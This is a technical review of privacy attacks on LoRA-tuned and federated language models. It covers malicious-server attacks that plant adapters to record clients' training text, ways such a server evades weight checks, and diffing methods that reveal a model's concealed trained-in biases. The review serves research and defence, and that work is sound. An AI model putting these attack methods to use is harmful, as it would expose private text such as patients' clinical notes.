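In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, around 14 absent tokens would exceed a gap of 3.5 by chance. This explains much of the loss in the largest batches, but not the drop at 16, where the gap is still wide. Repeated words may contribute, since the server picks M different words even if two texts share one.

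The percentages also overstate how much readable text the server gets. The server has a list of first words, a list of second words and so on, but can't tell which words came from the same text. For eight texts of 16 tokens, there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, ways to pick one word from each list. PEFTLeak solves this problem for images by adding a shared tag to all patches from the same image, but Sami and colleagues describe no such tag for MineGrad. They report only the share of tokens recovered from batches, not BLEU or ROUGE-L scores. A language model could probably join many of the words, but it might also produce fluent but wrong sentences, as FILM did.

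### Whether a client would notice

MineGrad disables the base model's feed-forward layers and nearly all of its attention, so the model assigns every text to the same class. Anyone who checked the loss would easily notice the damage. With 16 targeted positions, the constants in the paper imply an initial loss of around 9,000 on a text from any other class, compared with 2.3 for a model that guesses among ten classes.

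Sami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to preserve accuracy. They point out that training often runs unattended, and argue that the server needs only one round and can attack early in training, when everyone expects poor accuracy. A client that notices the problem later has already leaked its text. This is a good reason to run any check before sending the first update, but it does not make the attack hard to detect. An organisation that evaluates a base model before adopting it would reject this one immediately.

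Feng and Tramèr note that thousands of developers trust models from hubs such as Hugging Face without checking for tampering. In *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) recommend that model makers publish checksums as a short-term measure. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It would expose a doctored copy of RoBERTa, but it would not help if the server trained the base model itself, because there would be no trusted original to compare it with. MineGrad's threat model includes this case.

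The client can still inspect the weights. Garov and colleagues point out that layers that copy their input never occur naturally in the image models they studied, and that adding noise to hide these layers weakens the attack. Wang and Li extend this inspection to attention layers in Transformers. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) propose automatic checks for layers whose neurons are too similar, whose weights take too few values or whose matrices have unusually low rank. They tested these checks on image attacks. MineGrad's all-zero feed-forward matrices should fail all three, but a legitimate LoRA matrix that starts at zero would too, so a client would have to limit the checks to the base model.

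Some detectors would need more adaptation. Wang and Li's own test runs five training steps on 128 local samples and checks the weights for abnormal changes. This takes less than a second on a desktop with a powerful graphics card. Frozen weights do not change, so under PEFT the test could examine only the LoRA matrices and the classification layer. Garov and colleagues measure whether one example dominates a batch's gradient. MineGrad singles out positions and treats the texts in a batch alike, so it would probably pass their test.

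Wang and Li conclude that no malicious-server attack can be both highly effective and stealthy. MineGrad fits that pattern, but its damage comes mostly from rebuilding the base model. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroImprint, which leaves the base model intact and corrupts only an adapter to try to preserve the model's normal performance.

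## A malicious server that plants an adapter to record training samples

MineGrad reads the gradient of a single training step from a base model that no longer works. NeuroImprint's adapter records whole training texts while the client trains, and the server reads them from the finished update. Shi and colleagues designed NeuroImprint for conditions closer to real federated training, in which each client trains on its entire local dataset, often with Adam, and secure aggregation adds its update to the other clients' updates before the server sees it.

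### Why an update is harder to invert than a gradient

If a client takes T steps of plain gradient descent (SGD), the server sees only the weights before the first step, w₀, and after the last, w_T. With learning rate η, *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the difference as

w₀ − w_T = η(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{T−1})

where each g is the gradient at a different set of weights. The server never sees the intermediate weights, so an attack that matches gradients at w₀ is matching the wrong quantity, and the mismatch grows with T. The server could replay the client's training on each guessed text, but then every guess costs T steps. *NL-SME* (2025) avoids the replay by matching gradients at only two sets of weights, in experiments on images.

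Adam adds a second difficulty. For every weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, then moves the weight by η × m / (√v + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Each step therefore depends on all the earlier ones. The averages stay on the client's machine, and different training histories can produce the same update.

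Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, distinguish two benefits of this. Summing many updates makes individual examples harder to recover, and if the server recovers a text anyway, it can't tell whose it is.

### One neuron for each sample

NeuroImprint avoids the first two difficulties by giving each text its own neuron. If a neuron is active for only one text throughout local training, the other texts and steps contribute nothing to its gradient.

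The planted adapter sits beside the embedding layer and processes a text in four stages:

1. It shortens each token's embedding, in BERT from 768 numbers to 64, keeping the directions in which the vocabulary varies most. It then joins the shortened vectors end to end into one long vector x for the whole text.
2. It computes a score for x, using the same random weights in every neuron. Only the biases differ, so each neuron covers a different interval of scores.
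3. It applies an activation function that Shi and colleagues invented, the Ranged Linear Unit (RaLU). This passes a value on only if it lies between zero and the width of the neuron's interval.
4. It adds the result to the embeddings, with the same number in every coordinate of every token.

The server chooses the intervals by running public texts of a similar kind through the first two stages and setting the boundaries so that each interval receives an equal share of the texts.

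Suppose three neurons cover scores from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and the text "fever cough" scores 1.6. With ReLU, the text would activate the first two neurons, and the first neuron would mix nearly every text in the dataset. With RaLU, the text activates only the second neuron. In the four-word vocabulary, the text's long vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The server recovers this vector by dividing the neuron's weight change by its bias change. The first four numbers encode "fever" and the last four encode "cough", so the server gets the words in order.

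### Exact values under SGD, signs under Adam

Under SGD, the changes to the neuron's weights and bias equal their gradients times −η, so dividing the weight change by the bias change gives exactly x, as it does for any isolated input to a bottleneck adapter. Any steps the client takes while the neuron is inactive don't affect this result.

In Adam's first step, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so every weight moves by about η. The ratio therefore gives only the sign of each number in x. A vector that begins (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) comes back beginning (1, −1, 1).

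The appendix to the NeuroImprint paper derives this only for the first training step, but most neurons receive their text later. The result still holds at later steps because both averages stay at zero until the neuron's first gradient. At step 16, for example, each weight moves by about 0.49η instead of η, and the update still preserves only the gradient's sign.

Adam also keeps moving a weight after its gradient has returned to zero, because m fades gradually. With the typical settings, a neuron that was active only in the first step moves 67% as far in the second step as in the first, and 52% as far in the third. A neuron can therefore change more than once, but the division still works because the extra movement scales the changes in the neuron's weights and bias by the same factor. AdamW, the variant used in the experiments, also shrinks weights slightly at every step. The server can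 calculate and remove this shrinkage if it knows the client's settings.

### Getting one client's update out of the sum

As in MineGrad, the server sends the other clients an inactive version of what it sends its target. In this attack, all the biases in that version are set to the far end of the score range, so almost no text activates a neuron. Averaging over ten clients divides both the weight and bias changes by ten, so their ratio stays the same. The results were stable when Shi and colleagues varied the number of clients from 5 to 25.

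Pasquini and colleagues introduced this trick in 2021 and called it model inconsistency. In their simplest version, the other clients' gradients are zero throughout the model, so a client could notice and refuse to take part. NeuroImprint silences only the recording layer while the other adapters train normally, so a client would have to check that layer separately.

A better remedy is to make sure all clients received the same weights. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients exchange digitally signed copies of the weights or hashes (short codes computed from the weights). They also propose making the random masks that secure aggregation adds to each update depend on the weights the client received. The masks normally cancel in the sum, but with this change they cancel only if every client received the same weights. This takes no extra round of communication, although both proposals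 require clients to have a trusted way of knowing one another's public keys. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking for consistency.

Such a check would stop the server from singling out a client, but not from recording texts. The server could send the same malicious adapter to every client and recover texts without knowing whose they are. If ten clients had 800 texts each, 8,000 texts would be spread over 2,000 neurons, and only about 2% of them would be alone in a neuron. But Shi and colleagues point out that the neurons need not cover the whole range of scores. If they covered a tenth of it, about 800 texts would fall within their intervals, and some 540 of those would be alone. The server could cover another tenth in the next round.

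### What the attack recovered

In the main experiments, each of ten clients held 800 training samples and took 16 steps with a batch size of 50, which is one pass through its data. The server planted 2,000 neurons and used 2,000 separate samples from the same dataset to set the intervals. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2 3B. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the models. BERT was not tested on GSM8K.

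| Dataset and maximum length | Recovered, SGD | Similarity, SGD | Recovered, AdamW | Similarity, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 128 tokens | 66.5% to 77.4% | 0.990 to 0.997 | 62.7% to 74.6% | 0.767 to 0.830 |
| SQuAD, Wikipedia questions, 384 tokens | 64.2% to 75.0% | 0.979 to 0.997 | 53.1% to 77.2% | 0.668 to 0.926 |
| emrQA-mSQuAD, clinical questions, 384 tokens | 68.8% to 79.6% | 0.955 to 0.965 | 72.3% to 75.1% | 0.767 to 0.845 |
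| GSM8K, school maths problems, 512 tokens | 60.8% to 70.6% | 0.946 to 0.978 | 59.5% to 65.4% | 0.524 to 0.865 |

The paper's headline figure is that 59% to 79% of samples were reconstructed, although one result in the table is 53.1%. Shi and colleagues define the reconstruction rate only as the ratio of reconstructed samples and give no minimum quality for a text to count. They measure similarity as the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the original and recovered text, averaged over the reconstructed samples.

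Collisions between texts explain the recovery rates fairly well. Two texts with similar scores can fall into the same interval, although Shi and colleagues write that equally likely intervals ensure at most one sample in each. If 800 texts fall at random into 2,000 intervals, about 67% of them will be alone, and the texts will occupy about 660 neurons, which is 82% of the number of texts. Most of the reported rates are between 67% and 82%, or slightly below that range. The server would need about 7,600 neurons to isolate 90% of the texts.

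The rate fell when the server's own texts came from a different source. With intervals set on SQuAD and a target trained on MedQuAD, a set of consumer health questions, the attack on GPT-2 recovered 24.5% under SGD and 46.9% under AdamW. The rate was nearly twice as high under AdamW, which seems odd because Adam destroys information and the intervals at the start of training were the same. A mixture of two texts may be more likely to count as a reconstruction under AdamW.

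Under SGD, the published examples are word-for-word copies. One is a clinical note of about 200 words that includes the patient's diagnoses, medicines and time of death. The AdamW version of the same note still contains "coronary artery disease", "sepsis" and the names of most of the drugs, but the small words are wrong and the numbers are damaged. Shi and colleagues then had ChatGPT-5 tidy it up. The result reads well, but it gives the time of death as 7:20 a.m. on 17 October instead of 2:20 p.m. on 17 January, an error that would barely change a similarity score.

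Adam's signs may contain more information than these examples suggest. Sixty-four signs allow about 18 quintillion patterns, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary, and MineGrad identified tokens from signs alone. Yet NeuroImprint's AdamW reconstructions often have "onto" for "on" and "argues" for "and". A server might recover tokens much more accurately by comparing the recovered signs with the signs of each token's shortened vector.

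One AdamW example is hard to explain as a token-by-token lookup. The original GSM8K problem begins "Sarah bought 4 packs of gum. Each pack contains 12 sticks." The reconstruction begins "Sarah purchased four gum packs with 12 sticks each". A lookup can replace a word with a similar one, but it can't merge two sentences. The reconstruction may already have passed through a language model, although the paper presents it as the version before rephrasing.

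### Whether an invisible adapter can record anything

Shi and colleagues argue that the planted adapter does not affect the model. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean before rescaling it, so adding the same number to every coordinate does not change its output. For example, adding 1 to both coordinates of (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which has a mean of 1. Subtracting that mean gives (1, −1) again.

This proof of stealth conflicts with the recording mechanism. If the adapter's output can't affect the loss, the error signal δ that reaches the recording neurons is zero, and so are the changes that the server wants to divide. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, prove the corresponding result for gradients, which sum to zero across the coordinates after passing back through LayerNorm. The adapter's output layer gives every coordinate the same weight,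 so each recording neuron receives a multiple of that sum.

Training could make the output layer's weights unequal, because that layer's own gradient is not zero, but it changes only the output weights of neurons that were active. In a single pass with one text per neuron, each neuron's output weights are still equal when its text arrives. By this reasoning, the design as published would record nothing from an isolated text in BERT or GPT-2 until a second pass through the data.

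Some departure from the published description must therefore explain the reported results on those two models. GPT-2 normally applies dropout to the embeddings before the first normalisation, which would make the added numbers unequal and let some signal through. BERT applies dropout after the normalisation, so this would not explain its results. Rounding errors could also leave a tiny error signal. Adam might enlarge it to a normal step, but SGD would not, and the SGD results are the better ones. The paper's appendices do not address this problem. Shi and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could settle the question by printing the recording layer's gradient during one pass with BERT.

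Llama and Qwen have the opposite problem because they use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, note that such shifts change its output. RMSNorm leaves (1, −1) as it is but turns (2, 0) into about (1.41, 0). Gradients can reach the recording neurons in these models, but the adapter also disturbs the text's representation. The disturbance may be small, because RaLU passes on only values smaller than one narrow interval.

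Shi and colleagues measured the attack's effect on accuracy only with GPT-2, over 20 rounds on AG News. Accuracy was 84.2% to 84.5% with the attack and 83.6% to 85.3% without it. This is good evidence that the adapter does little harm to accuracy in that setting, but they did not measure accuracy for the models in which the cancellation fails.

A recording can survive a second pass over the data. If a text gives its neuron an error signal of 2 in the first pass and 1 in the second, SGD changes the weights by a total of −3ηx and the bias by −3η, so the ratio of the weight change to the bias change is still x. Under Adam, the ratio still gives the signs of x's entries.

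The greater danger is that changes to the neuron's weights move its interval, so that its own text may fall outside and another text may fall inside. Under Adam this could happen within a single pass, since each neuron has thousands of weights that all move by a similar amount. NeuroImprint has no mechanism like the data traps of Feng and Tramèr, which shut after capturing one input. A server in federated training can send a fresh adapter every round, but a client that makes several passes within a round would test the design harder than the published experiments did.

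### What the client has to install

The attack requires the client to run custom adapter code, not just load poisoned weights. An ordinary adapter handles each token separately and uses a standard activation function. The malicious adapter joins all the tokens of a text into one vector, applies RaLU, and copies the result back to every position. The attack would not work on a client that builds its adapters from a standard library and accepts only numbers from the server. It is more plausible if the server also supplies the training code.

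The client must also accept a large adapter at the embedding layer. For texts of 384 tokens with 64 numbers each, every neuron has 24,576 weights, so 2,000 neurons have about 49 million. Shi and colleagues put the adapter's memory use at about 200 MB for Llama-3.2, less than 3% of the model's size. For GPT-2, which has about 117 million weights, the same layer would be 42% as large as the model.

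Using LoRA for the recording layer would save this space but ruin the recording. The changes to a few hundred neurons form a matrix whose rows are multiples of a few hundred different text vectors, so its rank is also a few hundred, and a LoRA pair of rank 8 can't represent it. Shi and colleagues recovered 62.6% to 79.6% of samples with rank-8 LoRA in the Transformer blocks, but they kept the full-sized adapter in the embedding layer. The attack can therefore work with LoRA elsewhere in the model, but not on a client that trains only LoRA pairs, because that client has no full-sized adapter to record the samples.

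### TriShield

*TriShield* (Wei, 2026) proposes a defence against NeuroImprint that a client can run without the server's help. The defence resets suspicious neurons before training, fills Adam's running averages with gradients from public texts, and projects the finished update onto a few directions estimated from public texts. Wei reports that recovery falls to zero with no loss of usefulness.

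The evidence for this is thin. The main local test used GPT-2, 15 private texts and the eight rows of a rank-8 LoRA matrix as recording neurons, although Shi and colleagues say a recording layer can't be LoRA. It counted a row as a successful reconstruction if its gradient exceeded a fixed size. A further test checked for recovered tokens and found none with up to 1,024 private texts, but it attacked the same kind of LoRA rows. The large-scale results, which Wei labels as projections, start from recovery rates credited to NeuroImprint for the SST-2 dataset and the Llama-Guard-3-1B model, but Shi and colleagues used neither in their experiments.

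Filling Adam's averages would do little against the real design. Each public text affects only the neuron whose interval it falls into, so the 32 public texts in Wei's tests could disturb at most 32 of the 2,000 neurons. The rest would still start with empty averages, as the attack requires.

The projection should protect privacy, but it will probably make training less effective. In Wei's default setting it keeps about three directions, so the client sends the equivalent of three numbers. These are too few to contain a paragraph, but they also have to contain everything the client learned. The proof that nothing useful is lost assumes that the whole task gradient lies in the chosen directions, and the proof of privacy assumes that the recording neurons' gradients lie entirely outside them. In the local test, training accuracy went from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of one text out of 15,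 so the sample is too small to show whether the projection reduces accuracy.

The initial check is the most useful part. It flags nearly identical rows, and NeuroImprint's recording neurons all start with identical weights. Shi and colleagues themselves list repeated rows and unusual biases as signs to look for. However, a server could evade this check by giving each neuron different random weights. Wei dismisses this variant because it has no fixed assignment of texts to neurons, but the server doesn't need one in advance because it can read whichever neurons changed. If the scores were independent and each interval captured one text in 800, about 60% of the texts would still be alone in at least one neuron. To detect this variant, the client would have to look for the odd biases or the unfamiliar activation function instead.

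## Recovering content by comparing a tuned model with its base

Someone who downloads a finished adapter has no access to the gradients or updates from training, so they can only look for traces of the training text in the tuned model's behavior, where those traces are mixed with everything the base model had already learned. But the base model is usually public, so an attacker can run both models on the same text and look only at the differences.

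*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues, 2019) compared snapshots of language models before and after an update and found that the differences revealed detailed information about changes in the training data. LoRA makes this comparison easier because it adds an update AB to the base weights W0, giving W = W0 + AB. The adapter file therefore contains the difference itself, and leaving out AB restores the base model. An attacker without the weights can still compare the two models if it can get their full output probabilities.

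Comparing a tuned model with its base can reveal a topic, a fact or a sentence from the training data. Suppose the data includes the note "Juliana came in on 3 May with a fever". An attacker who learns that the model was trained on clinical notes has recovered a topic, and one who learns that Juliana had a fever has recovered a fact, whatever the wording. Recovering the sentence means reproducing the note itself, which ROUGE measures for gradient attacks. The strongest published results from comparing models concern facts.

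### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

In May 2026, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, introduced Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), a method for auditing tuned models that an attacker could use unchanged. It has three parts:

1. Run both models without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. The template encourages helpful answers, whereas a model without it simply continues a document.
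2. Start from an opening that suggests no topic: an empty text, "The", "In", "A" or "It".
3. At each step, give every candidate token v a score that rewards probability under the tuned model and penalises probability under the base model, then sample the next token according to the scores.

The score is

s(v) = (1 + β) log p_tuned(v) − β log p_base(v)

where β sets the strength of the subtraction. A cutoff removes any token whose probability under the tuned model is less than α times that of the most likely token. The default settings are β = 1 and α = 0.1. With β = 1, the chance of choosing a token is proportional to p_tuned² / p_base.

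Suppose the text so far is "The" and the vocabulary has three tokens. Fine-tuning on documents about drug approval has made "FDA" more likely and, by accident, "zebra" more likely too.

| Token | Base model | Tuned model | p_tuned² / p_base | CDD without cutoff | CDD with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 90% | 70% | 0.544 | 35% | 40% |
| FDA | 9.8% | 28% | 0.800 | 52% | 60% |
| zebra | 0.2% | 2% | 0.200 | 13% | 0% |

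The tuned model alone would usually continue with "city", as the base model would. After the subtraction, "FDA" is the most likely choice. The cutoff is 0.1 × 70% = 7%, which removes "zebra", a word that would otherwise appear in about one text in eight. Once "FDA" is in the text, both models condition on it, and the next step favours whatever fine-tuning added about the FDA.

The cutoff can also remove a genuine trace of the training data. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of "FDA" from 0.1% to 5% and left "city" at 90%, the cutoff would have discarded "FDA" despite its fifty-fold rise.

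### The test on planted facts

Brzozowski and colleagues tested CDD on 20 LoRA adapters that other researchers had trained to implant false facts. Each of five sets of facts was implanted in four models: Gemma-3-1B, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B. One set concerned a fictitious 12–0 vote by an FDA committee in favour of the ALS drug Relyvrio. Another was advice to bake cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the training documents.

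For each adapter, CDD generated 50 texts, ten from each opening. Qwen3.5-122B, a large language model, summarised what these texts showed the tuned model had learned. Qwen3.5-122B then graded its own description three times against the list of planted facts. A description that named only the topic could score at most 2 out of 5. It needed the central name or number for a 3, two to four specific facts for a 4, and at least five for a 5.

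CDD had an average score of 4 or more on 16 of the 20 adapters. With no opening text, the tuned Gemma model produced a text about the "unanimous 12-0 recommendation for Relyvrio", and from the opening "The" it produced the planted figure of a 37% reduction in functional decline. On one graphics card, generating and judging the texts took an average of 17 seconds per adapter for the three smaller models and 91 seconds for Qwen3-32B.

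The comparison method was the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). ADL runs both models on unrelated text and averages the differences between their hidden vectors. It looks up which tokens this average difference promotes, and adds the difference back into the model to steer its output. ADL averaged only 2.42 despite requiring full access to the weights. On the tuned Gemma model, it identified medical and pharmaceutical content but no drug name or vote count.

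The grading scale suits CDD better, because ADL can identify a topic perfectly and still score only 2. But the scale measures what matters for privacy, since someone harmed by a leak would care much more about a name and a diagnosis than about the word "medical".

The scores depend partly on which model writes the description. When GPT OSS 120B replaced Qwen, each of the 20 adapters averaged at least 4. Individual grades for the hardest one, the cake adapter for Qwen3-32B, ranged from 1 to 5.

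Grading against a list of planted facts also measures how many of them CDD found, but not how much of its output was invented. One generated cake recipe called for a quarter cup each of vinegar, olive oil and vanilla, but the list gives a quantity only for the vanilla. An attacker without the list couldn't tell which quantities came from the training documents.

### What the subtraction contributes

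Setting β to zero removes the base model from the formula and leaves ordinary sampling from the tuned model, with or without the cutoff. The table gives the average score over the five sets of facts.

| Model | Cutoff α | No subtraction (β = 0) | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 |
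| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 |

At the default cutoff, removing the subtraction lowers Qwen3-32B's score from 3.49 to 1.82, about the level of a vague topic. Brzozowski and colleagues take this as evidence that a large model's general knowledge hides what fine-tuning added. The bottom row suggests that the cutoff causes much of the drop. With neither a cutoff nor a subtraction, Qwen3-32B scores 3.13, so sampling from the tuned model alone often reveals the central fact. Without the cutoff, the subtraction still adds 0.8 to 1.2 points, a smaller gain than the comparison at the default cutoff implies.

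For Gemma, ordinary sampling with the cutoff scores 3.71, far above the 2.4 that ADL averaged on the same adapters. Most of CDD's lead on that model therefore comes from dropping the chat template and starting with a vague opening. Brzozowski and colleagues call both choices critical, but their sweep varies only β and α, so it is unclear how much each choice contributes.

The best cutoff differs between the two models. Gemma needs one to keep accidental tokens such as "zebra" out of the text, while Qwen3-32B works best without one. An attacker who doesn't know the planted facts can't score the results to choose a cutoff, but could try several settings and look for details that recur.

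### From a planted fact to a private sentence

The planted facts appeared repeatedly in the training documents. In the set about Roman concrete, 98.9% of the documents mention an invented researcher, Dr. Marina Castelletti. A private training set may also contain names that appear in nearly every document, such as a hospital or its head physician, and CDD would be a serious threat to those. This result may not extend to a patient who appears in only one note.

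CDD also recovered a name that nobody had meant to plant. Claude, which wrote the documents, repeatedly invented an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appears in 56% of the FDA documents and 48% of the texts that CDD generated from the FDA adapters. For the Kansas documents, which describe a fictitious referendum result, both figures are 25%, and for Roman concrete they are 43% and 14%. So CDD can reveal incidental details as well as the main subject, at least if they occur in a quarter or more of the documents.

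The cake adapters are a possible exception. The name Rodriguez appears in 0.5% of the released cake documents but in 49% of the generated texts. If the adapters trained on those documents, CDD found a rare name very easily. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that the adapters trained on a different version of the data, in which a later rewriting step had added the name far more often. They could not confirm this from the released files, so the case is weak evidence about rare names either way.

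The default cutoff would probably block most details that occur only once. Suppose the tuned model has learned to follow "Dr." with "Elena" half the time, and with a name that appears in only one of 10,000 documents about 0.01% of the time. The cutoff is then 5%, so CDD could never produce the rare name at that point, however many texts it generated.

An attacker could disable the cutoff. If the tuned model then reproduced each of 10,000 documents equally often, 50 generated texts would have a 0.5% chance of including any particular document, and the attacker would need about 6,900 texts for a 50% chance. Generating that many is feasible. The larger obstacles are that the model may not have memorised the document, and that the attacker would have to recognise it among thousands of plausible invented texts.

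Brzozowski and colleagues tested CDD on rank-64 LoRA adapters for LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained for a single pass over four existing public collections of reasoning questions. CDD scored 5 on all four when the training examples contained only questions and answers, and 3 to 5 when they also contained written reasoning. These scores reflect how well CDD identified the subject, type of task and format, not whether it recovered facts from individual questions. CDD also reproduced the wording of prompt templates, but a template appears in every example, so even one pass repeats it thousands of times.

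Brzozowski and colleagues call all of this verbatim recovery, but their scale counts names, numbers and mechanisms, and they report no score for how closely the generated sentences match those in the training documents. The test shows convincingly that someone who knows nothing about a LoRA adapter's training can recover repeated facts from the adapter. It does not measure the recovery of a sentence seen once, which gradient attacks can achieve when a batch is small enough.

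CDD also requires the probability of every token from both models, so it does not work through a service that reveals probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. Anyone who holds both the adapter and the base model, including each client in federated fine-tuning, can compute these probabilities. A client could run CDD on the averaged adapter after every round, although the averaging would mix the other clients' topics and facts together.

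### Diff Mining

CDD has to produce readable text, so it can miss tokens that fine-tuning made more likely but still left very unlikely. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this problem by generating no text. It runs the base and tuned models on ordinary web pages and compares their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The recommended settings of 1,000 pages and 30 positions per page give 30,000 positions.

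The result is a ranked list of tokens. For a model tuned on the false cake-baking facts, the list includes "Technique", "Professional" and "Frozen", even though the web pages were unrelated to baking. The cake models come from the same benchmark as CDD's, so they are probably LoRA adapters too.

Kocher and colleagues attribute part of ADL's weakness to its averaging of the change in hidden vectors. This method needs a strong, consistent signal, which fades when the training data also contains unrelated text. When they diluted the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary text, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio. Diff Mining is therefore the more realistic test for private data, since few organisations fine-tune on documents that all repeat the same claims.

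A harder case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Its makers had trained it to believe, for example, that the systems that score AI answers prefer recipes with chocolate, and then to conceal these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. At 12.5% of positions, "chocolate" was among the 100 tokens that rose most, and "Kotlin", a programming language, was among them at 14.9%.

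These tokens reveal topics but not facts. "Chocolate" does not reveal what the model learned about chocolate. Kocher and colleagues could match the word to a bias because they had the list of biases. An attacker would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" with no explanation. Such words could still be useful as openings for CDD or ordinary prompts.

The words the comparison reveals depend on the web pages used. School maths problems revealed "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities, and multilingual text revealed names of colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. An attacker who suspects that a model was trained on patient notes could therefore run the comparison on public medical text.

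When a model is trained not to say a word, its token probabilities can still contain clues to that word. Kocher and colleagues also examined a model trained to play a guessing game around the word "smile" without ever saying it. The tokens whose probability rose most compared with the base model included "photographers", "selfies" and "photos". Filtering the model's answers would therefore not protect a secret from someone who can read its probabilities.

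### What the weights alone reveal

Someone who has the adapter might try the span check from gradient attacks directly on A and B. After a normal training run, the check would face the same obstacles as with any update from many steps of Adam, and the attacker may not know A's random initial values. The exception is a single step of plain gradient descent, which normally leaves A at its initial values and gives the attacker the same information as a passive server.

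Four papers that work from finished weights target broader properties of the training data, and none of them recovered private text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks for public documents that could replace the private ones. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the data came from each category. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts attributes of the data, and *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) predicts the number of training images.

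| Source | Models | LoRA tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.2 | No test reported | Substitute documents trained a news classifier to 80% accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2 small | No test reported | Average error of 0.046 (BERT) and 0.104 (GPT-2) in each category's share |
| Han and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Stable Diffusion | Yes | Good prediction of facial attributes, poor prediction of emotions in text |
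| Salama and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Yes | Average error of 0.36 images for sets of one to six |

Morris and colleagues subtract the base weights from the tuned weights to find the direction training moved the model. They then search a public collection for documents that would move the base model in that direction, and have the tuned model label them. As printed, their formula sums the documents' individual scores, so it would choose the same documents as a simple ranking by score. Their results differ greatly from such a ranking's, so their program probably also corrects for overlap between documents.

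In the main test, the private data was 10,000 news articles, and the method chose 1,000 passages from a public collection of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. A new model trained on the chosen passages classified news with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real articles, so the method closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. But it hardly came closer to the text itself, as the distance between the chosen and real texts, measured on sentence embeddings, fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, a set made up entirely of real training texts scored 0.685.

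The method did better as Morris and colleagues raised the share of real articles mixed into the public collection. It may therefore help someone locate training data that has already leaked, but it cannot produce a document that is not in the collection. It would also need changes for LoRA, because it saves computation by using only the model's last layer, which an adapter confined to the attention layers does not change.

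WARP estimates proportions, such as the share of sports stories in a set of news articles. It creates 15 intermediate models by blending the base and tuned weights. At each one, it measures how strongly sample documents from each category would push the model towards the tuned weights, and a small network converts these measurements into estimated shares. For comparison with the errors in the table, guessing equal shares gives an error of 0.154. The attacker must already know the categories and have labelled samples from the same source. For a hospital's model, WARP might estimate the share of notes from each ward, which could be commercially sensitive but would rarely expose a patient.

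Han and colleagues read LoRA files without running the base model. Many pairs of matrices give the same product AB. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing A and B with AG and G⁻¹B can change every number in the file without changing the tuned model. Their method, W2T, therefore breaks the product into r pairs of directions, each with a strength, which are essentially the same for all equivalent matrix pairs. It then trains a Transformer to predict attributes from these directions and strengths.

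In a test close to the case of a private text, Han and colleagues trained 20,000 rank-8 adapters, each on a single short text, and tried to predict which of 28 emotions the text expressed. W2T scored 61.3 on AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks adapters that have an attribute above those that don't, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 89.6 on facial attributes for Stable Diffusion adapters, each trained on 21 photographs of one person. Each text adapter made only one to four passes over its text, so its weights may have changed very little. The poor score is therefore weak evidence that text adapters are safe, especially since they did not try to recover any words.

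Salama and colleagues found that LoRA matrices tend to have larger values when an image model has trained on fewer pictures, probably because it overfits them more. Their method estimates the number of training images by comparing the strengths in each layer's AB with those of adapters trained on known numbers of images, then taking a vote across layers. For sets of 1 to 50 images, it picked the right size out of six options 86% of the time. Flipping some of the training images horizontally lowered this to 60%. An attacker who knew the size of the training set would know when to stop looking for more examples, but no one has published a test of the method on text.

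## How much a LoRA-tuned model repeats when prompted

Many services return only text, which rules out Contrastive Decoding Diffing. An attacker must instead prompt the tuned model to write private text that it memorised during training. Several studies have measured how often this works after LoRA and after full fine-tuning, and their results differ on how much LoRA reduces this leakage.

### Free sampling and true prefixes

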